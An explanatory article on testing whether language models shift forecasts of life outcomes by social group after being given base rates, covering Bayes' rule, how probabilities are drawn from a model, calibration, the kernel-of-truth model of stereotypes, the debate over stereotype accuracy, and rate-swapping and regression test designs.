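# Whether language models forecast life outcomes differently by social group after seeing base rates

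## What is the right forecast when the base rate is known?

A base rate is the share of a given population that has a particular outcome. If 10 of every 100 workers in a country lose their jobs in a given year, the base rate of job loss there is 10%. A large language model can take this figure in its prompt and estimate how likely a particular worker, such as a 58-year-old woman, is to lose her job that year. Life outcomes like this also include diagnoses, loan defaults and arrests. Researchers want to know whether the model's estimate departs from what the base rate supports when the prompt also mentions race, sex, age or class, and if so, whether it shifts toward a common stereotype.

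Modest forecast errors matter when a decision depends on a cut-off. A lender that refuses applicants above a 15% risk of default will accept someone forecast at 12% but refuse the same person at 16%. Caseworkers use similar cut-offs to decide which families to visit first. In health care, AI tools already help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). Laypeople also increasingly ask language models for triage advice, according to *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026), which tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category.

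A forecast for one person differs from a belief about a group, and both differ from a decision. A model may estimate that 12% of a group will default, give one member a 30% chance of defaulting because of her debts, and still recommend the loan. Of the three, the forecast is the one with a correct answer, at least in principle. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cognitive biases in language models, defines bias as a systematic deviation from an answer that a researcher can compute. For forecasts about people, researchers can compute that answer with Bayes' rule.

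### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule says how to revise those odds in the light of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the evidence among people who have the outcome divided by its frequency among people who do not. Suppose the yearly risk of job loss is 10%, and the prompt adds that this worker's employer has frozen hiring. If hiring freezes are three times as common among workers who lose their jobs as among those who keep them, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

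Counting workers gives the same result. Of 1,000 workers, 100 lose their jobs and 900 do not. If 60% of those who lose their jobs and 20% of those who keep them work under a hiring freeze, there are 60 workers under a freeze who lose their jobs and 180 who keep them. So 60 of the 240 workers under a freeze, or 25%, lose their jobs. The figure is this low because nine times as many workers keep their jobs as lose them. Many people expect a higher figure because a hiring freeze sounds like strong evidence.

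Facts about a particular person beyond group membership, like the hiring freeze, are called individuating information. How far they should move a forecast depends on how reliable they are. A rumour of a hiring freeze circulates at safe firms nearly as often as at shaky ones, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should stay close to 10%.

The rule also lets us measure a model's error as the difference in log-odds between its forecast and the correct one. If a model answers 40% where 25% is right, its odds are 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 3. They are twice what they should be, so the error is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Percentage points would be a poor measure because a four-point difference means different things at different levels. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, while going from 50% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.2.

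### Three kinds of prompt

The correct forecast depends on what the prompt contains, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating different prompts alike.

Suppose a prompt says only that 12% of workers in a certain group lose their jobs each year and that a particular worker belongs to the group. The right forecast for that worker is 12%. The rate already reflects whatever is distinctive about the group, so a model that raises its forecast because of the group label counts the label twice. There may be good reason to depart from the figure, for instance if the model's training data included a newer one, so the prompt in a careful test states that the figure is correct and current.

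Suppose a prompt gives the overall rate of job loss, 10% of all workers, and also includes the worker's group. If there are two groups of equal size with true rates of 12% and 8%, a model that forecasts 12% for workers in the first group and 8% for workers in the second is correct. Its forecasts are better than 10% for everyone because they use a real difference between the groups that the prompt left out.

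The overall rate still limits which group forecasts are coherent, because the group rates, weighted by group size, must average to it. If the overall rate is 10% and the two groups are the same size, they cannot both have a rate of 12%. If one group made up only a fifth of the workforce, rates of 18% for that group and 8% for the other would also average to 10%. This check cannot detect an exaggerated gap between groups. If the true rates in two equal groups are 12% and 8%, forecasts of 16% and 4% still average to 10%, but they triple the real difference, as an exaggerated stereotype might. Detecting that error requires knowing the true group rates from another source.

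When individuating information is available, the right forecast is the one Bayes' rule gives after starting from the most specific base rate available. In the hiring freeze example, the likelihood ratio of 3 raises the forecast to about 29% for a worker from the group with a 12% base rate, and to about 21% for a worker from the group with an 8% base rate. The same evidence can therefore properly lead to different forecasts for two people, provided the likelihood ratio is the same in both groups.

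Sometimes, though, the evidence makes the group label redundant. If one group loses more jobs only because more of its members work in retail, and the prompt describes a retail worker, the forecast should be the same for either group. Whether the label is redundant in a given prompt depends on facts about the world, which can be hard to establish. It is even harder to say how strong the evidence from a realistic detail is, such as a gap in a CV, because few such details have a known likelihood ratio.

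### The lawyers and the engineers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found a way around the same difficulty in their study of human judgment, *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that a panel of psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short sketch of each. They told another 86 people the same story, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches, which they were told had been picked at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants could earn a bonus for coming close to the estimates of an expert panel.

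Nobody knows how strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles suggests that a man is an engineer, but the design doesn't require knowing. The same sketch should count equally as evidence for both groups, so the likelihood ratio cancels out when one compares them. Only the starting odds differ, at 70 to 30 for one group and 30 to 70 for the other, so the final odds should differ by a factor of 5.44 for every sketch. If people who had heard of 30 engineers gave a man a 50% chance of being one, people who had heard of 70 should give him about an 84% chance.

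They came nowhere near that. The average estimate was 50% among those told there were 30 engineers and 55% among those told there were 70. Yet when asked about a man they knew nothing about, they typically answered 30% and 70%, which was exactly right. The most telling sketch was of Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability, high motivation and friendly colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky designed it to reveal nothing about his profession, so the answers should have been the same as for the unknown man, but the median was 50% in both groups. Even an uninformative description led people to ignore a base rate they had used correctly without one.

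Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge how well a sketch resembles their picture of an engineer and ignore the number of engineers.

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, were less sure that neglecting base rates is a fixed habit of mind. A stated rate is relevant to a person only if that person is a random draw from the population in question. The 1973 participants had only the experimenters' word that the sketches were drawn at random, and the experimenters had in fact made them up. Gigerenzer and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 97 students in Constance. When the instructions only asserted random sampling, swapping the rates moved the average estimate by 9.8 points. When the students drew a folded description from an urn themselves, it moved by 17.3 points, and the effect for the description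 of Dick rose from about 1 point to about 18. The effects with the urn were still smaller than Bayes' rule requires, but they were much further from neglect of the base rate.

Both sides of this exchange apply to language models. Changing the rate while keeping the description fixed works as well on a model as on a student, for the same reason. But a prompt that gives a 10% rate and then describes a man doesn't specify how he was selected. The people whose files reach a caseworker or a loan officer are rarely a random sample of the public, so a model may be right to give the public's rate less weight for such a person. A test can count this as a mistake only if the prompt specifies that the person is a random member of the population.

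### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model can write down a number, as a student in Constance did. The prompt asks how likely the outcome is, and the model writes a verbal probability, such as "25%". Researchers can also use the probabilities the model computes while producing text. A model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and record the probability of "yes", which is called a token probability.

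Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used both methods on records from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. One prompt listed ten facts about a respondent and offered two answers, A for an income below $50,000 and B for an income above it. They divided the model's probability for the higher-income letter by its total probability for both letters. They averaged the results over both orders of the options, because models tend to favour an option for its position. The other prompt asked for the probability of the higher income as a number between 0 and 1.

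Token probabilities are easy to misread, although they look like the more direct measurement. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a fair coin. Both put more than 99% of the probability on "heads", although both could describe the correct odds for such scenarios when asked. The 99% measures how likely the model is to write the word "heads". Similarly, if a model is asked to play out a worker's year, the probability it puts on "fired" is not a forecast. Including numbers in the prompt does not fix the problem. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested sentences such as one about a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles, where the probability on "red" should be about 15%. The token probabilities differed from the stated proportions and changed with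 the choice and order of words.

The wording before an answer can change a model's confidence in it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer to a factual question fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answer's average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced it. Confidence in a factual answer differs somewhat from a forecast about a person, but both are measured the same way.

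In medicine, the probability a model assigns to its next word can be unrelated to the patient's chance of having a condition. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models on the records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. The next-word probabilities all fell between 32% and 34%. The percentages the models wrote out were hardly more useful, since neither method distinguished patients with a condition from those without it any better than chance. Far stronger models have since replaced these two, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but a next-word probability still may not match the probability of the outcome.

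Researchers now often choose how to measure a model's forecast based on the type of model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a test of Bayesian inference by language models, uses token probabilities for models that answer at once and written probabilities for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps first. The written probability also matters for studying effects on people, because it is the one that a nurse or a loan officer sees.

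### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the outcome happens. Among people given a forecast of 25%, for example, a quarter should go on to have the outcome, and the same match should hold at every other level. A single case can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because a worker with a 25% risk of losing a job either loses it or keeps it. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency within bands of similar forecasts, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band.

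By this measure, how the model was asked made a large difference in the census study. GPT-4o mini had an error of 0.24 when Cruz and colleagues used the probabilities of its answer letters and 0.05 when it wrote a number. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, the error fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. Instruction-tuned models tended to push the letter probabilities towards 0 or 1, even though ten facts about a person cannot determine what that person earns. Asking for a written number does not always help, however. On one knowledge test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that written confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability in English and clearly worse in African languages.

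Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving everyone the base rate, without distinguishing between individuals. In the workforce where 12% of one group and 8% of the other lose their jobs, a forecast of 10% for everyone is calibrated overall but not within either group. Forecasts of 12% and 8% are calibrated within both. Forecasts of 16% and 4% are not, because only 12% of the people given a 16% forecast lose their jobs. Those forecasts still average 10%, so checking each group separately exposes an exaggerated gap that the overall average hides. Whether a calibrated forecast is also fair is a separate dispute.

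Such checks are still uncommon. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage tools, most of which were older types of tool than language models. They found that the tools ranked patients by risk well but that the studies reported calibration incompletely, and they call for calibration checks by subgroup before hospitals adopt the tools routinely. Developers of language models publish even less about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures.

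## How can a true difference between groups become an exaggerated belief?

Psychologists have long suspected that many stereotypes start from a real difference between groups and exaggerate it, an idea called the kernel-of-truth hypothesis. The forecasts of 16% and 4% for groups with true rates of 12% and 8% fit this pattern, because they identify the group with the higher rate but overstate the gap. In *Stereotypes*, the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) turned the hypothesis into a mathematical model. Their model builds on Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people see a trait as typical of a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if few members have it.

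### Why Floridians seem old

The model centers on representativeness, which is the share of a group that has a trait divided by the share of a comparison group that has it. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are 65 or over, and far more are between 19 and 44, but people picture Floridians as elderly because the oldest bracket is where Florida differs most from the rest of the United States. People also picture the Irish as red-haired, though only about one in ten is, because that share is larger than in other countries.

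Bordalo and colleagues assume that people have the true distribution somewhere in memory but retrieve a distorted version of it. In the form of the model that is easiest to calculate with, a person takes the true share of each type in the group, multiplies it by the type's representativeness raised to a power θ (theta), and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

believed share is proportional to true share × (share in the group ÷ share in the comparison group)^θ

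With θ at zero, every multiplier is 1 and the belief is accurate. As θ rises, distinctive types crowd out common ones.

One consequence is that people exaggerate differences between averages. Suppose the ratio rises steadily along a scale such as age, so that each older bracket is more distinctive of Florida than the one below it. People then give too much weight to the old when they think of Florida and to the young when they think of everywhere else, so they overestimate Florida's average age and underestimate the average elsewhere. Bordalo and colleagues prove this for any weighting that rises with representativeness, whether or not it is a power function. They apply it to the SAT, a US university entrance exam. In 2013 men averaged 531 out of 800 in mathematics and women 499, and men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. Perfect scores are rare for both sexes, but someone who thinks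 of them first will overestimate the difference between the two averages.

### Two groups and one outcome

A life outcome divides people into two types, those who have it and those who do not. For the groups with true job-loss rates of 12% and 8%, we set θ to 1. Job loss is 1.5 times as common in the 12% group, so we multiply the 12 people in every 100 who lose their jobs by 12/8, which gives 18. We multiply the 88 who keep their jobs by 88/92, which gives 84.2. The total is 102.2, so the believed job-loss rate is 18/102.2, or 17.6%. The same steps give a belief of 5.3% for the 8% group.

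Odds offer a shorter route. Dividing the weighted share who lose their jobs by the weighted share who keep them makes the rescaling cancel out, which leaves

believed odds = true odds × (odds ratio between the groups)^θ

Here the odds ratio is the group's own true odds divided by the other group's. On the log-odds scale, the belief about the 12% group is too high by θ times the true gap between the groups, and the belief about the 8% group is too low by the same amount. The believed gap is therefore 1 + 2θ times the true gap.

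| θ | Belief about the 12% group | Belief about the 8% group | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 17.6% | 5.3% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 3.4% | 2.25 |

The distortion is symmetrical in log-odds but not in percentages, so the average belief can differ from the true overall rate. If the groups are the same size and θ is 1, the beliefs average 11.4%, although 10% of all workers lose their jobs.

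Differences in rare outcomes are especially prone to exaggeration, because a four-point gap is a larger odds ratio when both rates are low. If the true rates are 5% and 1% and θ is 1, the believed rates are 21.5% and 0.2%.

The belief also depends on which comparison group comes to mind. When the 12% group is compared with a group whose rate is 15%, it is the safer of the two, and the formula gives a believed rate of 9.5% instead of 17.6%, although the true rate is still 12%.

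Bordalo and colleagues derive base-rate neglect from the same model. Consider a disease that 5% of people have and a test that detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. About 49% of those who test positive are ill. Because illness is far more common among them than among people who test negative, the formula with θ at 1 raises the judged probability of illness from 49% to more than 99%. On this view, people who ignore how many engineers are in the room make the same mistake as people who think most Floridians are old.

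### T-shirts and politics

To test whether a comparison group can change what people remember, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in coloured T-shirts for 15 seconds. In one version, each group had 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other, the girls were the same but the boys' green shirts were blue instead, so only girls wore green. The colours swapped roles from one participant to another. After a few unrelated questions, participants named the most common colour in each group and estimated the numbers, with an incentive to be accurate.

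When the two groups wore shirts in the same colours, 35% of answers wrongly gave the less common colour as the most common. The figure was 46% when the less common colour was unique to the group. There was actually one more shirt in the common colour than in the less common one. On average, participants who saw groups with matching colours thought there were 0.54 more, while those who saw contrasting groups thought there were 0.72 fewer.

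People have no prior experience with cartoon children in green T-shirts, so the result is good evidence that distinctiveness can distort a belief without prejudice. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because no boy wore green in the contrasting version. That makes the ratio infinite, and under the power rule everyone would have remembered only green. The effect was also inconsistent across samples. It appeared in five of six samples (741 people in all) in the T-shirt experiment and others like it, but in only three of five (402 people) in related experiments that used an ordered scale.

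Bordalo and colleagues used two existing surveys of American politics to study beliefs about real groups. In one, by Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 moral questions, some for themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The other, the American National Election Survey, asked more than 20,000 people between 1964 and 2012 to place themselves and the two main parties on various issues. Counting each issue in each year separately gave 111 comparisons. In 109 of them, people overestimated how far apart the two sides were, by an average of 0.62 points on a six- or seven-point scale.

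As the model predicts, people exaggerated most when a group's most common answer was not the one that most distinguished it from the other group. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, conservatives' most common answer was also their most distinctive, and people misjudged their average by only 0.09 positions. On the importance of caring for the weak, the two answers differed, and people were off by 1.06. Beliefs about one side also depended on where the other side stood. For a given average among conservatives, people thought conservatives were further to the right on issues where liberals were further to the left.

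One weakness of the election survey is that respondents placed the parties, while the true figures came from ordinary liberals and conservatives. A respondent could reasonably think a party is more extreme than its voters. This mismatch can't fully explain the exaggeration, because respondents in the moral survey were asked about a typical liberal or conservative and exaggerated slightly more.

### Accurate beliefs and plain prejudice

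An older economic theory of stereotypes, statistical discrimination (Phelps 1972; Arrow 1973), involves no exaggeration. An employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is uses the average for the applicant's group as evidence, and the employer's belief about that average is correct. Such an employer would put the risk of job loss at 12% for one group and 8% for the other, which amounts to setting θ at zero. The practice can still hurt reliable workers from the 12% group, because employers judge them partly by the group's average. Arrow also showed that it can create the difference it relies on, because members of a group have less reason to train if employers expect little of them and reward their training poorly.

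Other scholars have assumed that stereotypes are false. Adorno and colleagues (1950) thought they expressed the prejudices of the people who hold them, and later writers suggested that powerful groups maintain false beliefs about minorities because they benefit from them. Bordalo and colleagues accept that this may explain some important cases but think it leaves out too much, because many stereotypes are flattering, some are true, and stereotypes change over time. For example, Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated at the start of the twentieth century, and as high achievers by its end.

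More recent research also links stereotypes to what people see around them. A study co-written by the psychologist Alice Eagly found that people were more likely to see women as the kinder and more caring sex in countries where women were more concentrated in jobs such as teaching, according to Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026). People can correctly observe who does which job but misunderstand why.

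These theories are easiest to tell apart when two groups have the same true rate. Every ratio is then 1, so the kernel-of-truth model predicts no gap in beliefs for any value of θ. Statistical discrimination also predicts no gap, but prejudice could produce one. When the true rates differ, prejudice could even lead people to believe that the group with the lower rate has the higher one. An exaggerated gap in the right direction fits the kernel-of-truth model but doesn't prove it, because frequent news stories about a group can also make a trait easy to recall. These comparisons assume that the true rates are known, but a recorded rate, such as an arrest rate, may not measure the behaviour that people care about.

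### The dispute over accuracy

Research associated with the psychologist Lee Jussim suggests that people often give fairly accurate figures about real groups, which they would not do if they exaggerated as a rule. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, define stereotypes as people's beliefs about groups and their members, true or not. Researchers test their accuracy by comparing people's estimates with census records, large surveys or pooled results from earlier studies.

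In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim counts more than 50 studies that have compared people's estimates about groups with the real figures. When researchers average many people's estimates, the averages nearly always correlate with the real figures at above 0.50. About half of the correlations for individuals are also above 0.50. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large.

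However, beliefs about groups can correlate highly with the true rates and still greatly exaggerate the differences. Suppose five groups have job-loss rates of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, and someone believes that the rates are 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. Every gap is three times too wide, yet the correlation is 1, because it depends only on whether the believed gaps are proportional to the true ones. Averaging many people's estimates removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an exaggeration that everyone shares.

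Many of these studies also report how far each estimate is from the real figure, which researchers need to know to detect exaggeration. Jussim counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 10%, or a quarter of a standard deviation, of the real figure, and as inaccurate if it is off by more than 20%, or half a standard deviation. Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020) used these limits in *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* and note that Jussim himself calls them arbitrary. The limits also seem lenient for rare outcomes. If the 10% means ten percentage points, estimates of 17.6% and 5.3% both count as accurate for groups whose true rates are 12% and 8%.

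*Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarises Eagly and Hall's review of 57 studies of what people believe about differences between men and women. People correctly judged which sex scored higher in 85% of 673 comparisons. Their beliefs correlated with the real differences at 0.77 for group averages and 0.54 for individuals. They overestimated the size of differences in personality, behaviour and social attitudes but underestimated it in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance.

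The underestimates are a problem for the kernel-of-truth model, which predicts exaggeration wherever a difference runs steadily in one direction. Something else, perhaps a reluctance to give extreme answers, must outweigh the tendency to exaggerate in those areas. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on race and gender is mixed and that the evidence of exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. Jussim concedes that people generally exaggerate political differences and that stereotypes of national character are often wrong. Their positions are closer than their rhetoric implies, though Jussim dislikes the phrase "kernel of truth" because it suggests that stereotypes are mostly false.

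The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that the accuracy research measures the wrong kind of belief. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is a generic statement, one about a category as a whole, and people accept it although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the virus. Yet they reject "books are paperbacks", even though most books are. People can therefore accept a generic statement with little statistical support, but in one line of experiments, those who heard an unfamiliar one typically assumed that it applied to more than 90% of the category. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, good estimates of percentages do not make them accurate.

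Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He accuses them of a mistake common in his field, describing a mental process that should cause errors and then assuming the errors occur without measuring them. He argues that if people had no grasp of the statistics, their estimates would not correlate with the real figures. He adds that someone can agree that Alaska is cold without thinking it is always cold everywhere in Alaska.

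That is a good answer to the charge that people don't know the numbers, but a weaker one to Bian and Cimpian's other point, that people may know the numbers and not use them. They cite an experiment by Khemlani and colleagues (2012) on what people expect of an unfamiliar member of a category. Agreement with a generic statement predicted those expectations considerably better than people's own percentage estimates did. Bian and Cimpian call the conclusion bold and ask for more research. But a forecast about one person is this kind of expectation, so we can't tell how people judge individuals just from the accuracy of their beliefs about groups.

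### From the group to the person

*Sex Stereotypes and Social Judgment* (Locksley, Borgida, Brekke and Hepburn, 1980) found that a little information about an individual could remove the effect of a stereotype. People who knew only someone's sex thought a man more likely than a woman to be assertive. Once they read about a single occasion on which the person had behaved assertively or passively, they judged men and women who had behaved the same way to be equally assertive. By Bayes' rule, that is right only if sex provides no further evidence of assertiveness once the behaviour is known. Otherwise, some of the difference should have remained, and the participants neglected a base rate they themselves believed.

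Even irrelevant facts about a person can make people rely less on their views of that person's group. Fein and Hilton, in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, asked people whether they would vote for a political candidate. Participants relied less on their attitude to the candidate's party when they also had personal details that were irrelevant to the choice, especially details of a kind that is often useful in other contexts. Similarly, Dick's uninformative description led people to ignore how many engineers there were.

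Jussim reads the wider literature as showing that people are roughly rational, because they rely on stereotypes when they know little else about a person and mostly drop them when they have clear, relevant facts. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* confirmed that a person's gender has little effect on how others judge them, but the effect did not grow when the facts about the person were less informative, although it should have if people weighed gender against those facts. Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, note that facts contradicting a stereotype reliably change people's stated judgments, but that earlier studies have had mixed results on whether such facts remove the group's influence on associations measured by reaction time.

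People also sometimes keep relying on group differences that the facts have made irrelevant. Researchers at Harvard and MIT demonstrated this in 2017 in experiments with 5,138 participants. In one scenario, a charity invites medical professionals to an event based solely on whether they are doctors or nurses, and doctors are more likely to be invited. Men are more often doctors, so a man has a better chance than a woman if nothing else is known, but sex should make no difference once the profession is known.

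Gender made a large difference to the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36. They rated a female nurse's chance at 5.58 and a male nurse's at 3.70. The researchers called the error base-rate intrusion and found it again with race, nationality and age. The result for nurses is odd, though, because male nurses would have received higher ratings if participants had simply been influenced by men's better overall chances. Instead, participants seem to have given lower ratings to people who did not fit the stereotype of the job.

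The original scenario's wording contributed to the error. It mentioned that men are more often doctors and that more men than women would be invited. When the researchers deleted both statements and described each person more distinctly, the gap between male and female nurses almost vanished (4.46 against 4.61), and the gap between doctors shrank to a quarter of a point. No single change was enough on its own. Stating a group rate can therefore encourage people to use it where it no longer applies. A language model prompt that gives group rates before describing a person has much the same form.

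McCauley and Stitt (1978) tested whether people's beliefs about groups are consistent with each other. They asked what percentage of Germans are industrious, what percentage of all people are industrious, what percentage of industrious people are German and what percentage of all people are German. By Bayes' rule, the last three answers determine the first. For example, someone who answers 45%, 60% and 30% to those three should say that 90% of Germans are industrious. People's direct estimates correlated at 0.91 with the estimates calculated from their other three answers.

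Three studies published in 2024 repeated the exercise with 2,652 participants and eight groups, including men, lesbians and lawyers, and found correlations of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79. These results show that people's answers are fairly consistent with one another, but not that they are true, because someone with wildly exaggerated views could pass the test as long as those views were consistent.

The researchers also divided participants' estimate of the share of a group with a trait by their estimate of the share of all people with it. This ratio is similar to representativeness, but the comparison group is everyone in the world. In the first study, stereotypical traits averaged 1.18 and other traits 0.87, as expected, but the pattern was reversed for Black people. Every positive trait in that study scored above 1 and every negative trait below 1, whether or not it was part of the stereotype.

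Participants may not have held a negative belief, or may have been unwilling to state one. Tetlock and colleagues (2000) coined the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that belong in a Bayesian calculation but offend a moral, religious or political community. Jussim and colleagues argue that the same pressure has kept psychologists from studying the accuracy of stereotypes. The 2024 researchers suspected that their participants felt a similar pressure, but scores on a questionnaire about controlling prejudiced reactions did not predict who answered this way, so the explanation is still a guess.

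## How can a test tell a stereotype from an ordinary error?

Suppose a prompt gives a yearly job-loss rate of 10% for workers over 55, and a model puts the risk for one of them at 14%. The forecast is too high, but the worker's age may not be the reason. The model might answer 14% for a worker of any age, because it overestimates job loss in general or handles small percentages badly. A researcher has to vary the age label and the stated rate separately to tell these explanations apart.

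### Swapping the rates

The researcher gives the model a rate for a named group, such as 10% for workers over 55, tells it that the figure is correct and current, and asks about a randomly chosen member of the group. Without other facts about the person, the model should forecast the stated rate. The researcher then changes only the label, from workers over 55 to workers under 35, and keeps the rate at 10%.

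Say the model answers 14% for the older worker and 9% for the younger one. The departure of each answer is

departure = logit(forecast) − logit(supported forecast)

where logit is another name for log-odds. The logits of 10%, 14% and 9% are −2.197, −1.815 and −2.314, so the departures are +0.38 and −0.12. They differ by 0.50, which means that the model gave the older worker odds about 1.65 times as high on the same stated rate. If the common stereotype is that older workers are the first to go, both departures are stereotype-consistent. The researcher should decide which direction counts before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is easy to find a stereotype that fits.

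Testing with a single rate can't show whether the model uses the rate at all. In the next step, half the prompts give a rate of 12% for older workers and 8% for younger ones, and the other half swap the two figures. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer. One departs from the given rate by the amounts just calculated, whatever that rate is. The other two ignore the age label, but one pulls every forecast toward 50% and the other pushes every forecast toward 0% or 100%.

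| Model | Older, 12% stated | Younger, 8% stated | Older, 8% stated | Younger, 12% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by the label | 16.7% | 7.2% | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| Pulls toward 50% | 16.9% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| Pushes to extremes | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% |

Before the swap, the label-driven model and the one that pulls toward 50% give the older worker almost the same forecast. Afterward, the label-driven model still puts the older worker at higher risk, even though the stated rate for older workers is now lower. The forecasts of the other two models swap along with the rates.

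Invented groups serve as a control. A model has no stereotype of "Velmarians", so its answers about them show how it handles a stated rate without one. If it also answers 14% for a Velmarian when the stated rate is 10%, the +0.38 shift in log-odds is not due to age.

Even a meaningless label may not be neutral. People favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, and *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) looks for the same tendency in language models. Using several invented groups, and never telling the model that it belongs to one, is therefore safer. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how reliable another player's reports were, with trivial descriptions of the player as a control. Several models declined to judge more often when the player was described as left-handed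 or tall. A fair test therefore compares a real label with a trivial one rather than with no label.

### What the regression separates

With many stated rates and several groups, a regression does the sorting:

logit(forecast) = slope × logit(stated rate) + group term

A model that repeats the stated rate has a slope of 1 and a group term of 0 for every group. A slope below 1 means the model underuses the rate. If the group terms are all positive and equal, the model overestimates the outcome for everyone. If a difference between group terms remains after the swap, the label itself changes the forecast.

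In log-odds, the label-driven model in the table gives the older worker a forecast 0.95 higher than the younger worker's before the swap and 0.05 higher after it. The stated rates have opposite effects in the two versions, so averaging the two differences cancels those effects and leaves 0.50, the effect of the label. Half of 0.95 minus 0.05 is 0.45, which equals the full gap between the stated rates, so the slope is 1.

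The base rates shown to the model should include some above 50%. Near 10%, a model that overestimates every risk looks much like one that pulls forecasts toward 50%, because both forecast too high. At 90%, the model that overestimates risk still forecasts too high, while the one that pulls toward 50% forecasts too low. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a similar regression on people's judgments to separate predicting an outcome too often from being too extreme.

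The regression is related to the Grether (1980) model from economics, which *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes as a version of Bayes' rule with separate weights for the base rate and the evidence. Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated weights of 0.68 for the base rate and 2.20 for the evidence in a set of human participants, so they gave the base rate too little weight and the evidence too much. If a prompt adds a fact such as a hiring freeze, the researcher can include the logarithm of its likelihood ratio in the regression and check whether the language model gives that fact more weight for one group than for another.

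### Gaps that need no stereotype

The two label-blind models in the table still distort the difference between groups. The model that pulls forecasts toward 50% has a slope of 0.8 and shrinks the true gap of 0.45 in log-odds to 0.36. The model that pushes forecasts to extremes has a slope of 1.73 and widens the gap to 0.78. Someone who saw only the unswapped prompts might think the group labels led the first model to understate the difference and the second to exaggerate it.

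Measuring the gap in percentage points would lead to the opposite mistake. The first model's forecasts are 4.5 points apart, more than the true 4, and the second's are only 1.6 points apart.

A general push to extremes can also widen the gap between two groups, which makes it resemble the kernel-of-truth pattern, but the resulting forecasts differ. Kernel-of-truth exaggeration moves the two forecasts apart, so a gap of 0.78 would mean forecasts of about 13.9% and 6.9%. A general push to extremes lowers both, to 3.1% and 1.4%.

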